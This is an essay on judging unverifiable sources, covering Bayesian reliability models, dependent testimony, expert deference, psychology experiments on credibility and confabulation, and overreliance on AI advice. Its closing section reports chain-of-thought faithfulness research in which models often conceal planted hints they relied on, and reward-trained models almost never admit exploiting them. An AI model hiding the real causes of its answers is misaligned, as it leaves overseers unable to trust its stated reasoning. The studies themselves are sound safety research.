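Olsson's model differs most from Bovens and Hartmann's when a source is usually wrong. A thermometer whose scale was fitted upside down reads "hot" whenever it is cold, but it is still useful to anyone who knows about the mistake. In Olsson's model, a yes counts against the claim when *M* is below 0.5. If *M* is 0.3, a yes lowers the probability of the resignation from 0.1 to less than 0.05. In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, a source can do no worse than guess.

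Merdes and colleagues simulated both kinds of listener to see how close they came to the truth. Each listener received ten reports from one source about one claim, and revised its opinion of the source and the claim after every report. The researchers varied how often the source was right, from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and how often such claims were true. They ran each combination 1,000 times. They also included a listener whose trust stayed fixed at about two-thirds, and one that knew the source's true reliability.

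When the listeners started undecided about the claim, the Olsson and Bovens–Hartmann listeners, which revised their trust, did almost equally well, and surprisingly, neither did much better than the listener whose trust never changed. All three failed badly with sources that were usually wrong. The Olsson listener could in principle have discovered that it was hearing lies, but it started by mildly trusting the source, so it leaned towards the first false report. The next false report then seemed to confirm both the claim and that the source was reliable.

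The researchers then told the listeners how often claims of this kind were true. This helped the Olsson listener recognise some misleading sources. But when the source was very reliable and such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the Olsson listener did worse than the listener with fixed trust, and worse than it had done without the extra information. When a good source correctly reported an exception, the Olsson listener treated the unexpected report as evidence that the source was unreliable.

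These results come from simulations with one source, one claim and ten yes-or-no answers. A listener who hears a source on many subjects, and can check some of them, is in a better position. Still, the simulations show that revising one's trust in a source based on one's own expectations can be nearly useless, even when every step looks sensible.

They also leave open how a rational listener should handle a series of reports. Suppose the stranger first says yes and later says no about the same week. If the journalist revises both probabilities after each answer and starts from the results when she hears the next, the probability of the resignation ends at 0.19. It ends at 0.15 if he says no first. The order shouldn't matter, since she has heard the same two answers. She can avoid the problem by considering both answers together. On Bovens and Hartmann's assumptions, she can then conclude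 from the contradiction that he was guessing, and the probability of the resignation returns to 0.1.

Merdes and colleagues regard the joint calculation as the correct Bayesian one but object to it too. The journalist would have to foresee every report she might receive, or remember them all and redo the calculation each time. They also object that her initial estimate of the source's reliability never loses its influence, so she doesn't really learn how reliable the source is. The second objection seems too strong, because in the joint calculation she does learn from a contradiction that the source is worthless. But they are right about a source that never contradicts itself. Ten yeses in a row fit an honest source and a true claim just as well as a habitual liar and a false one. If the journalist has no way to check, she can choose between the two only by her initial trust in the source,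 and neither model specifies how much trust that should be.

### Followers, copies and people who choose well

In the journalist's table, copied reports add nothing. Goldman has a proof of this which applies well beyond simple copying. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a claim. The weight of their agreement is the product of two ratios:

When X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio their beliefs provide for it is [Pr(X believes it | true) / Pr(X believes it | false)] × [Pr(Y believes it | X does, true) / Pr(Y believes it | X does, false)].

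The left-hand ratio is the weight of X's opinion alone. If Y is a blind follower, he is certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so the right-hand ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X on only 40% of questions but is no more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Y can also be partly independent. Suppose the second official hears the first official's reasons and thinks them over. If he agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds of a resignation by 1.5. The journalist's probability of a resignation would rise from 0.25 to 0.33, while a fully independent source would have raised it to 0.5.

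A large majority can therefore be weaker evidence than a small minority. If one official says yes, nine others say yes because the first did, and two more independently say no, the probability of the resignation falls from 0.1 to about 0.04. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts don't influence one another unless she has evidence that they do. Goldman rejected this as a default. Even experts who have never met have often learned from the same teachers or relied on the same authorities.

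Coady thinks Goldman's argument depends on an unjustified assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection using the example of a weather forecaster. Suppose a forecaster predicts a cold day, and several sensible people who know her record believe it entirely on her word. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters. If so, their trust is some evidence that she is reliable, and therefore that the day will be cold. Coady calls people with this skill meta-experts.

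In the journalist's case, suppose the second official only repeats what colleagues tell him, but he repeats reliable colleagues 90% of the time and unreliable ones 30%. If he repeats the first official's "yes", the probability of a resignation rises from 0.25 to 0.44, even though he has no information of his own about the minister.

This is consistent with Goldman's mathematics. On these figures, the second official will repeat the yes 70% of the time if the minister is resigning and 30% if he isn't, so he isn't a non-discriminating reflector as Goldman defines one. Coady shows that someone can pass Goldman's test without examining the question, by choosing well whom to follow. The guru's disciples may add evidence if they chose him for his good record, but not if they would have followed any guru.

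In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains both cases with the rule that an additional opinion adds nothing if the listener could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions she already had. The journalist learns something when she discovers that the second official trusts the first. But if she already knew that he trusts the first official completely and always repeats him, she learns nothing from his next repetition.

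Barnett was replying to Lackey, who had denied that one needs a special principle about dependent opinions. In her view, someone who relies on another person sensibly, by checking that person's reliability, does add support, while the opinion of someone who merely parrots can be discounted because he is not a rational equal. Barnett grants much of this, but he describes a case where nobody parrots anyone. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of others judge it by how they strut. Both methods are 90% accurate, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker who knows all this should think male and female equally likely, because once one person has applied the strut method, the agreement of the rest is certain.

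How much evidence followers add also depends on why they began to follow. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy the choices of those who went before them. If the first two diners in a street choose the same restaurant, the third may join them even after hearing that the one next door is better. Everyone after that sees an even longer queue, so the hundredth diner's choice provides almost no evidence about the food.

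Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists had accepted the findings of a few colleagues, they would know how to recognise competent work in their field, so their acceptance would still count. He is less convinced by Coady's similar argument that a rumour normally becomes more credible as it spreads, because each person who passes it on has judged it plausible. Alexandra objects that people who share a false belief will find false rumours plausible, as antisemites in medieval Europe did with the story that Jews murdered Christian children. He notes that workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, because people there have a stake in the truth, some have relevant information, and everybody knows who exaggerates.

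### Adopting a source's probability

Some sources give a probability and not a yes or no. The simplest rule for using one is full deference: if the source gives a claim a probability of *x*, so should you. Formally,

Pr(claim | the source's probability is *x*) = *x*.

Preemption, by contrast, concerns what happens to your own reasons, and doesn't by itself determine how confident you should be. Full deference is appropriate when the source is well calibrated and knows everything relevant that you know. If such a forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, you should be 70% sure of rain.

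In *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004), Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for deferring to an expert. A database expert has more information than you do, while an analyst expert is better at working out what the information means but may lack some of yours. You should defer fully to a database expert who has all your evidence and more. With an analyst, you should instead adopt the probability she would give if she had your evidence too. Suppose a radiologist says that a shadow on a scan has a 40% chance of being a tumour, but she doesn't know that the patient hit her breast on a door last week. The patient should tell the radiologist about the injury and adopt the revised probability instead of the 40%.

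The distinction also affects how to combine opinions, which a rule for deferring to one expert doesn't settle. Suppose the patient starts at 50%, and two doctors who have run separate tests with unrelated errors each say 70%. Each test multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise her probability to about 84%. If the doctors instead analyzed the same scan, their agreement is mostly evidence that neither made a mistake, and she should stay near 70%.

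Full deference can also fail with an expert who is too cautious. Suppose a radiologist's figure has always been 80% when there was a tumour and 30% when there wasn't, but she has never compared her figures with the outcomes. When the radiologist says 80%, a patient who knows this record should be certain of a tumour rather than 80% confident.

Kevin Dorst and colleagues, in *Deference Done Better* (2021), propose a weaker rule called total trust. If you learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate should also be at least *t*. The patient in the last example satisfies this rule if she started at 50%, because she becomes more than 80% sure on hearing "80%" and less than 30% sure on hearing "30%". They developed the rule mainly for modest experts, who are not certain that they deserve deference. They show that totally trusting someone is equivalent to preferring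 to use her opinions rather than your own for every decision, and also to always expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours.

Many useful sources don't meet even this weaker standard. A surgeon who is right 80% of the time when he says "99%" is overconfident, and nobody who knows this should be 99% sure on his word, but his statements are still informative. A patient can treat "99%" as a signal, find out how often he says it when he turns out to be right and when he turns out to be wrong, and apply Bayes' rule to those two rates as she would to a program's flags.

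### When the argument makes the arguer irrelevant

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), an essay on the website LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a listener who can follow a source's argument may not need to consider the source at all. Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist, but if both set out their full reasoning, one should judge the reasoning and ignore who gave it.

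The underlying idea is conditional independence. An expert's belief is evidence for a claim because good arguments tend to support true claims and experts tend to believe what good arguments support. Once you know the argument, the expert's belief has nothing to add:

Pr(claim | argument, expert believes it) = Pr(claim | argument).

The argument then "screens off" the expert, meaning that the expert's opinion adds no further evidence. Similarly, a wet street is evidence of rain, but someone standing in the rain learns nothing more from the street.

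Reading an argument makes an expert's opinion of it redundant, or "screens it off", only if the reader has the whole argument and can judge it. Suppose an engineer's report concludes that a dam is safe, and includes the calculations but not the measurements of the rock underneath. A reader checks the calculations and finds no mistake, so the conclusion now depends on the measurements, which she thinks have a 60% chance of being sound. Then she hears that a senior engineer who has seen the measurements endorses the report. If he would endorse sound measurements 95% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time, she should now be 88% sure that they are sound. Although she has checked the calculations herself, his endorsement is still evidence about the measurements she couldn't see.

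The source's competence also still matters when an argument is fully public but too difficult for the reader, as a radiologist's report is for most patients. Yudkowsky concedes that authority never becomes completely irrelevant in practice, because an expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side. For example, a listener can judge every step of an argument correctly and still not know that a later experiment contradicted one of its premises.

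The reader also cannot assume that the hidden part of an argument is as good as the visible part, even if the visible part is flawless, because someone who chooses what to show will often show the strongest part.

### When a calculation may itself be wrong

Even an argument that has passed inspection may contain a mistake that nobody noticed. For most purposes a small chance of this makes little difference, but it can matter enormously when the argument concludes that something is extremely unlikely. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discuss the problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with calculations about whether a particle collider could cause a disaster as their main case. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

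Pr(X) = Pr(X | A) × Pr(A) + Pr(X | not A) × Pr(not A).

Suppose experts calculate the risk of a disaster as one in a billion, but their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the total risk. The calculated risk adds only about one in a billion. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure.

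A more precise calculation would hardly lower the total probability. If the experts refined their result to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake. To lower it, they would have to make a mistake less likely or find separate reasons to think the disaster is improbable.

Serious mistakes of this kind happen. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but the bomb released about 15. They underestimated it largely because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the reaction.

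The hardest figure to justify is the risk if the argument is flawed. A reader who finds a flaw in an argument for safety is left with the estimate she would have made without it, much as the journalist returns to her original 0.1 when she discovers that her source was guessing. The flaw isn't itself evidence of danger. If her estimate without the argument would have been one in a trillion, the possibility of a flaw adds almost nothing to the experts' one in a billion. Choosing a large number here can make a harmless machine look dangerous, so the number needs its own evidence, such as how similar machines have behaved.

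A second argument for safety can help a great deal. Suppose it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and either argument, if sound, would limit the risk to one in a billion. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. If both arguments use the same wrong figure from a handbook, they fail together, and the risk stays at about one in a million.

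## Experiments on people judging sources they cannot check

A listener who has an opinion of a source can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to believe its report. Psychologists have tested whether people reason even roughly this way, usually by showing them a short message, naming its source and asking how convincing the message is. Because the researchers write both the message and the description of the source, they can change one and keep the other fixed.

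### Who said it and what they said

Early research on persuasion treated the source and the argument as alternatives. In a 1981 experiment, Richard Petty and colleagues gave students arguments for requiring everyone to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Students who thought the exam might apply to them responded mostly to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mostly to whether an expert had written the arguments.

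According to the probability models, a listener should consider both the strength of the evidence and the reliability of the person reporting it. Suppose she is undecided about a claim, and a test supports it. If the test is right 70% of the time, she should be 70% sure, and if it is right 99% of the time, 99% sure. If she instead hears the result from someone who reports it faithfully 60% of the time and otherwise picks an answer at random, she should be 62% sure with the weaker test and 79% sure with the stronger one. The stronger test adds 29 percentage points when the messenger is fully reliable but only 17 with this less reliable one. Psychologists call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the other.

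Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, looked for such an interaction in two experiments. In the first, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because one or fifty experiments, depending on the version, found no side effects. He has read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be, from 0 to 10.

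Both the source and the strength of the evidence made a large difference. Strong evidence from a good source scored especially high, but this interaction was small. The published test statistics imply that the source explained about 39% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained, the strength of the evidence about 21%, and the interaction 2%.

An interaction that small is weak support for Bayes' rule in particular. It depends on treating the step from 3 to 4 on the rating scale as equal to the step from 7 to 8, so stretching the scale slightly could remove it. Many other rules that give evidence more or less weight depending on its source would also produce an interaction.

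In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink called FIZZ would give them energy, read a recommendation, and then rated their belief again. The recommendation came from a consumer watchdog or from the same dubious email address. It contained statistics, praise from athletes, or remarks about the drink's bubbles and name.

The watchdog clearly beat the email only when the message was praise from athletes, by about 1.8 points on the 0–10 scale (calculated from the test statistics). With the statistics, the email did slightly better, though with 20 people in each group the difference could easily be chance. Hahn and colleagues point out that a better source can make either more or less difference as the evidence improves, because belief has less room to rise near the top of the scale. That is correct, but it means they would have counted an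 interaction in either direction as support. The experiment is better evidence for the simpler point that people with nothing at stake in an imaginary drink still paid attention to both the message and its source.

### Knowing and telling the truth

Sources can mislead people because they don't know the answer or don't want to reveal it. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, built a Bayesian model of the argument from expert opinion that includes both expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, people's ratings of claims backed by an expert were broadly consistent with the model's predictions.

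The model shows why more expertise may add little. Suppose a carpenter with surplus oak to sell tells a customer that oak is right for her floor. An honest expert would say so 90% of the time if oak were right and 10% of the time if it were not, an honest non-expert would answer at random, and a dishonest seller would always recommend oak. The customer puts the chance that the carpenter is an expert at 80% and the chance that he is honest at 50%. His advice then multiplies the odds that oak is right by about 1.5. Proof that he is an expert would raise that factor only to 1.7, while raising his chance of being honest to 90% would raise it to 3.2.

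A good fit between such a model and people's ratings shows that their opinions are consistent with each other, but those opinions may still be wrong about the expert. A customer could be badly mistaken about the carpenter's honesty and still give ratings that fit the model perfectly.

### Distrusting whoever says something surprising

In the Bovens–Hartmann model, an improbable claim lowers trust in whoever makes it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people react this way. Participants read, for example, that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, or that drinking plenty of fluids is. The researchers attributed the claim to Michael, whom they described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Some participants rated the claim before and after learning who had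 made it, and others rated Michael before and after learning what he had said.

| Participants | What they rated | Average change on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 99, mostly recruited through Lund University | The claim | +1.84 with a reliable source, −0.72 with an unreliable one |
| 131, recruited in the same way | The source | +0.45 after an expected claim, −1.12 after an unexpected one |
| 79 online workers | The claim | +2.23 with a reliable source, −1.73 with an unreliable one |
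| 79 other online workers | The source | +0.51 after an expected claim, −0.20 after an unexpected one |

The last figure, −0.20, is too uncertain to show that trust fell. One possible reason is that the claims weren't surprising enough. The online workers who rated the "unexpected" claims gave them an average of 4.31 out of 10 before hearing about a source, compared with 2.96 in the Lund group. A claim near the middle of the scale gives a listener little reason to think less of the speaker.

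Collins and colleagues gave more attention to the cases where participants believed a claim less after an unreliable source, such as a drug addict, made it. These cases fit Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's, since participants seemed to treat the drug addict as usually wrong rather than as merely guessing.

Participants may instead have given the claim some credit when they first saw it without a source, as Burge thinks people are entitled to do with anything they are told. They could then have withdrawn that credit on learning that it came from a drug addict, without counting his word as evidence against the claim. The unreliable sources were also a mixed group. *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the Lund experiments, lists among them a five-year-old with a toy weather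 station and an oven salesperson on commission. The child's word about the temperature in Stockholm is probably worthless, while the salesperson has a reason to mislead. An average over both can't show which of them people thought likely to be wrong.

In the last of the 2018 experiments, the researchers never mentioned reliability to the 416 online workers who took part. In one scenario, participants imagined overhearing Michael recommend a cough remedy to somebody else. He then told them that a new medicine, Fluentem, could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Across scenarios, participants rated the second claim 0.64 points lower when the first had been unexpected rather than expected. So people carried their distrust from one topic to the next without being prompted.

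The experiment doesn't show whether 0.64 was too much or too little. It is reasonable to distrust a man's view of heart medicine because he recommends valium for coughs, if one has good reason to think valium is a bad cough remedy. But someone with poor reasons would lower her trust in the same way and give the same ratings. In the probability models, this habit of judging a source by one's own beliefs lets two people who start with different beliefs come to disagree more.

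### Three economists from one school

In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (2018), Jens Koed Madsen, Ulrike Hahn and Toby Pilditch tested whether people give less weight to agreement between sources that share a background. They recruited 100 people online to consider whether the UK stock market would crash within six months. Participants learned that the historical chance was 5%. Three economists then said, one after another, that they were completely certain of a crash.

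Trust in the first economist fell after his prediction and recovered when the others agreed with him, although he had said nothing more. The earlier example of the journalist phoning strangers about a minister's resignation shows the same pattern. By the end, participants put the probability of the crash at 65% on average. They then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and followed the same theories. The average fell to 32% if the school had a bad reputation and to 55% if it had an excellent one.

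These results are roughly in the direction the model predicts, but their sizes are far from its predictions. Participants initially gave the crash a probability of 29%, nearly six times the historical figure they had just read. They also rated economists' reliability at 64%. If an unreliable economist predicts a crash half the time, three independent predictions should have raised the probability to over 97% for someone with those beliefs. Even if unreliable economists predict crashes 90% of the time, the result would be about 91%. The participants' answer of 65% is what a single economist's prediction would justify. The calculation is rough because it uses averages and individuals differed, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

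Their caution may have been sensible, since people could have assumed from the start that economists read the same data and make the same mistakes. They may also have thought that anyone completely certain of a crash is a poor economist.

The fall to 55% conflicts with the Bovens–Hartmann model of a shared background, in which the school links the economists only through its quality. In that model, a listener who learns that the school is excellent should trust each economist at least as much as before, so her belief in the crash should not fall. The participants probably reacted instead to the economists' shared theories, since three people who apply the same wrong theory will all be wrong, however good their school.

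Telling people that a school is bad also gives them a reason to distrust each of its graduates, whether or not the graduates agree with one another. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, therefore ran a version in which the school's quality was unknown. Of 100 new participants, 51 learned that the economists had attended the same school and 49 that they had attended different ones. Belief in a crash fell in the first group, with no sign of a fall in the second. A direct comparison showed no clear difference between the groups in this scenario, but it did show one in a second scenario, where biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow.

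The researchers told these participants about the connection and then immediately asked for new ratings, which strongly hinted that it mattered. Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil (2019) gave less of a hint in *The Illusion of Consensus*. Their participants read several reports that agreed. For some readers the reports drew on separate original sources, and for others they all relied on the same one. Both groups were equally confident in the conclusion, even when people had just said that agreement between separate sources is more believable.

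In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022), Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues found that readers in earlier experiments may have failed to favor separate sources over a repeated one because it was unclear that the separate sources were independent. When the researchers made this obvious, people did find separate sources more persuasive. So people can discount repetition, but they need to notice both that some reports share an origin and that others don't. Newspapers seldom make this clear to their readers.

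### Distrust after a visible error

Research on machine advice began with simple statistical formulas. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as predicting business students' performance from their applications. Before choosing whether to tie their bonus to a formula's forecasts or a person's, some participants saw how the formula's forecasts had turned out. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

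An error is a reason to trust a formula less, particularly for someone who expected it to be perfect. But the participants had to choose between two imperfect forecasters, so only their relative accuracy mattered for that decision.

People who haven't seen a formula fail can have the opposite bias. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave all participants the same advice on tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph. Some participants believed the advice came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from people. They moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied less on the advice and were less accurate as a result.

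Both groups of Logg's ordinary participants received the same advice, so the experiment shows the effect of a label. It can't show whether either group gave the advice the right weight, because that depends on how accurate the source is compared with the person it advises.

### When an explanation only makes people agree

Explanations meant to help people tell good advice from bad may just make them accept more of it, and a study that reports only final accuracy can miss this. Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a user accepts 60 of its right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so she is right 70 times. With explanations, she accepts 72 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, so she is right 74 times. Her score improves even though she catches only two mistakes instead of ten, and it is still lower than the 80 she would get by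 accepting every answer.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by using programs about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the program's help than alone. Adding explanations of the program's answers didn't improve their results further, but it made them more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

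Explanations can reduce people's reliance on wrong advice when they make the advice easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Across five studies with 731 participants, how often people followed wrong advice depended on how hard the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. People seem to check when checking is easy or worth the effort. But a patient can't check a diagnosis by following an explanation, the way anyone can trace a route through a maze to see whether it runs into a wall.

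Language models have made the problem more common because they give fluent reasons for nearly everything. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, participants overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their estimates were also worse than the model's internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

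Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. This might be a reasonable habit carried over from judging other people. A witness who is inventing a story may run out of details, so a long account is some evidence that she was there. But a language model can explain a wrong answer at length as easily as a right one. If long explanations are equally common for right and wrong answers, length should not change the listener's confidence.

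Steyvers and colleagues also changed the explanations to express doubt when the model's internal confidence was low. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they became better at picking out the wrong answers. This remedy works only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, so it would not help with mistakes the model makes with high confidence. More accurate models could close the gap between confidence and accuracy without users getting better at spotting errors.

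In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested other cues with 308 participants. Explanations again made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. These cues let users judge an answer by more than its fluency, because they can open a source, and they can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject.

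In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people to assess answers to medical questions. Doctors wrote some of the answers, and a language model wrote the rest, which physicians then sorted by accuracy. Participants found the model's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would often follow them. The study probably measures belief better than action, because participants only reported what they would do.

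### When nobody states the reliability

People's judgments match the probability models most closely when the experimenter has helped them assess the source. A description such as "drug addict" or "independent consumer watchdog" strongly suggests how far to trust the source. Madsen and colleagues went further by defining reliability and asking participants to rate economists on it before the first economist gave an opinion. Someone who has just rated economists at 64 out of 100 is more likely to use that rating when judging an economist's claim than someone who hears an economist on the news.

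Even then, people's changes in belief match the theory mostly in direction. Hahn and colleagues discuss an older series of experiments in which people watched a researcher draw coloured chips from a bag. If the bag holds either 80% or 20% red chips, each red chip drawn should multiply the odds that it is the mostly red bag by four, but people changed their beliefs by less than that. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the participants didn't fully trust the researcher, who had usually fixed the order of the chips in advance. If so, their caution could be rational. But allowing for distrust also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any small change in belief fits Bayes' rule if one assumes enough distrust. Researchers would have to measure the distrust separately to rule that out.

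Users of language models mostly have to judge the reliability of answers themselves, and they rely on cues such as length and fluency. They also have to decide what to ask. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) studied the whole exchange in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used a language model, and others used whatever they would normally use at home. When the models worked alone from the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Participants using the models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the group without them.

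Misplaced trust can't explain all of that gap, because some users left out symptoms the model needed and others didn't accept its correct suggestions. But a hospital that saw only the 95% figure would badly overestimate how much the model would help its patients.

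## Experiments on whether stated reasons are the real ones

A radiologist might report a probable cancer and add that the mass has spiky edges. Her remark can serve as an argument, because such edges are a warning sign, and a second radiologist can look at the images and judge how strong the argument is. It can also serve as a causal report of what led her to the conclusion, and this may be false even if the argument is good. Perhaps she made up her mind when she read the family doctor's letter, which said he suspected cancer, and only then looked for something on the images to support him.

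A patient who can't judge the images needs the causal report more. Suppose she knows the family doctor's opinion and puts the probability of cancer at 20%. If the radiologist worked from the images alone, and her reports of cancer multiply the odds by 8, the probability rises to 67%. If the radiologist would have agreed with the family doctor's letter whatever the images showed, it stays at 20%. An accurate causal report also indicates what would have changed the radiologist's mind, and so which other patients she is likely to misdiagnose.

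### People who cite the wrong cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people are often mistaken about what caused their own judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the researchers asked whether position had affected it, virtually everyone said no.

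They also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and participants had to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds of this hint. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found helped no one. They all credited this useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

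The explanations in these two experiments differ greatly in quality as arguments. A shopper who praises the weave of her stockings has given a bad reason for preferring them, since the other three pairs have the same weave. One of Maier's participants said he had realised that the cord would swing if he fastened a weight to it. That is a good reason to expect the pendulum to work, wherever he got the idea, and anyone in the room could test it.

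Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own behaviour by applying general theories about what usually causes it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on a job applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect a rating. In the table, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

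| Rating | Participants' reports and the actual effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the participants and the outsiders were right about intelligence, where most people already know what ought to count. A listener would have learned little from the participants' explanations that she couldn't have guessed.

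These results have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In other experiments, the detail that the researchers varied may have been one cause among several, and participants could have been right that another mattered more. Each figure in the table is also based on averages for only five details, so the low figures are imprecise and may hide individuals who knew what had influenced them. Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of the Bellows experiment found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

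The researchers also asked their questions after the event. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people might explain their judgements more accurately if someone interrupted them while they were making one, or told them beforehand to pay attention to how they made it.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

The stockings experiment can't show which shoppers were influenced by position, since some would have picked the right-most pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a method that can identify individual false explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographed faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed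 the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including trials where participants said afterwards that they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

Some of the explanations can't have been true, because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had. Others matched the original choice. For example, one man holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Independent raters compared explanations of switched and unswitched choices and found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion, so a listener could not have identified the invented reasons by how confident or detailed they sounded.

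Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switch but were too embarrassed to mention it. According to the summary of later research in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people miss such switches even when researchers take account of attention, engagement and social pressure. However, when researchers switched tastes and smells, participants detected up to a third of the switches overall, and up to half when the two options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

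A more serious difficulty is that the participants had false information about what they had chosen. Someone holding a photograph she apparently picked can reasonably look at it to work out why she picked it. The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain choices they never made. Johansson and colleagues mention the more radical possibility that people normally invent their reasons, but the explanations of unswitched choices could all have been accurate and still have sounded like the explanations of switched ones.

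### Planting a hint for a language model

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines this reasoning as faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they often use a test like the stockings experiment, with the advantage that they can ask the same model the same question twice.

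1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of those cases include an acknowledgement of the hint in the written reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Rewarding the models for correct answers raised these rates modestly, but the improvement then levelled off. Models that had learned in training to rely on hints to earn rewards mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

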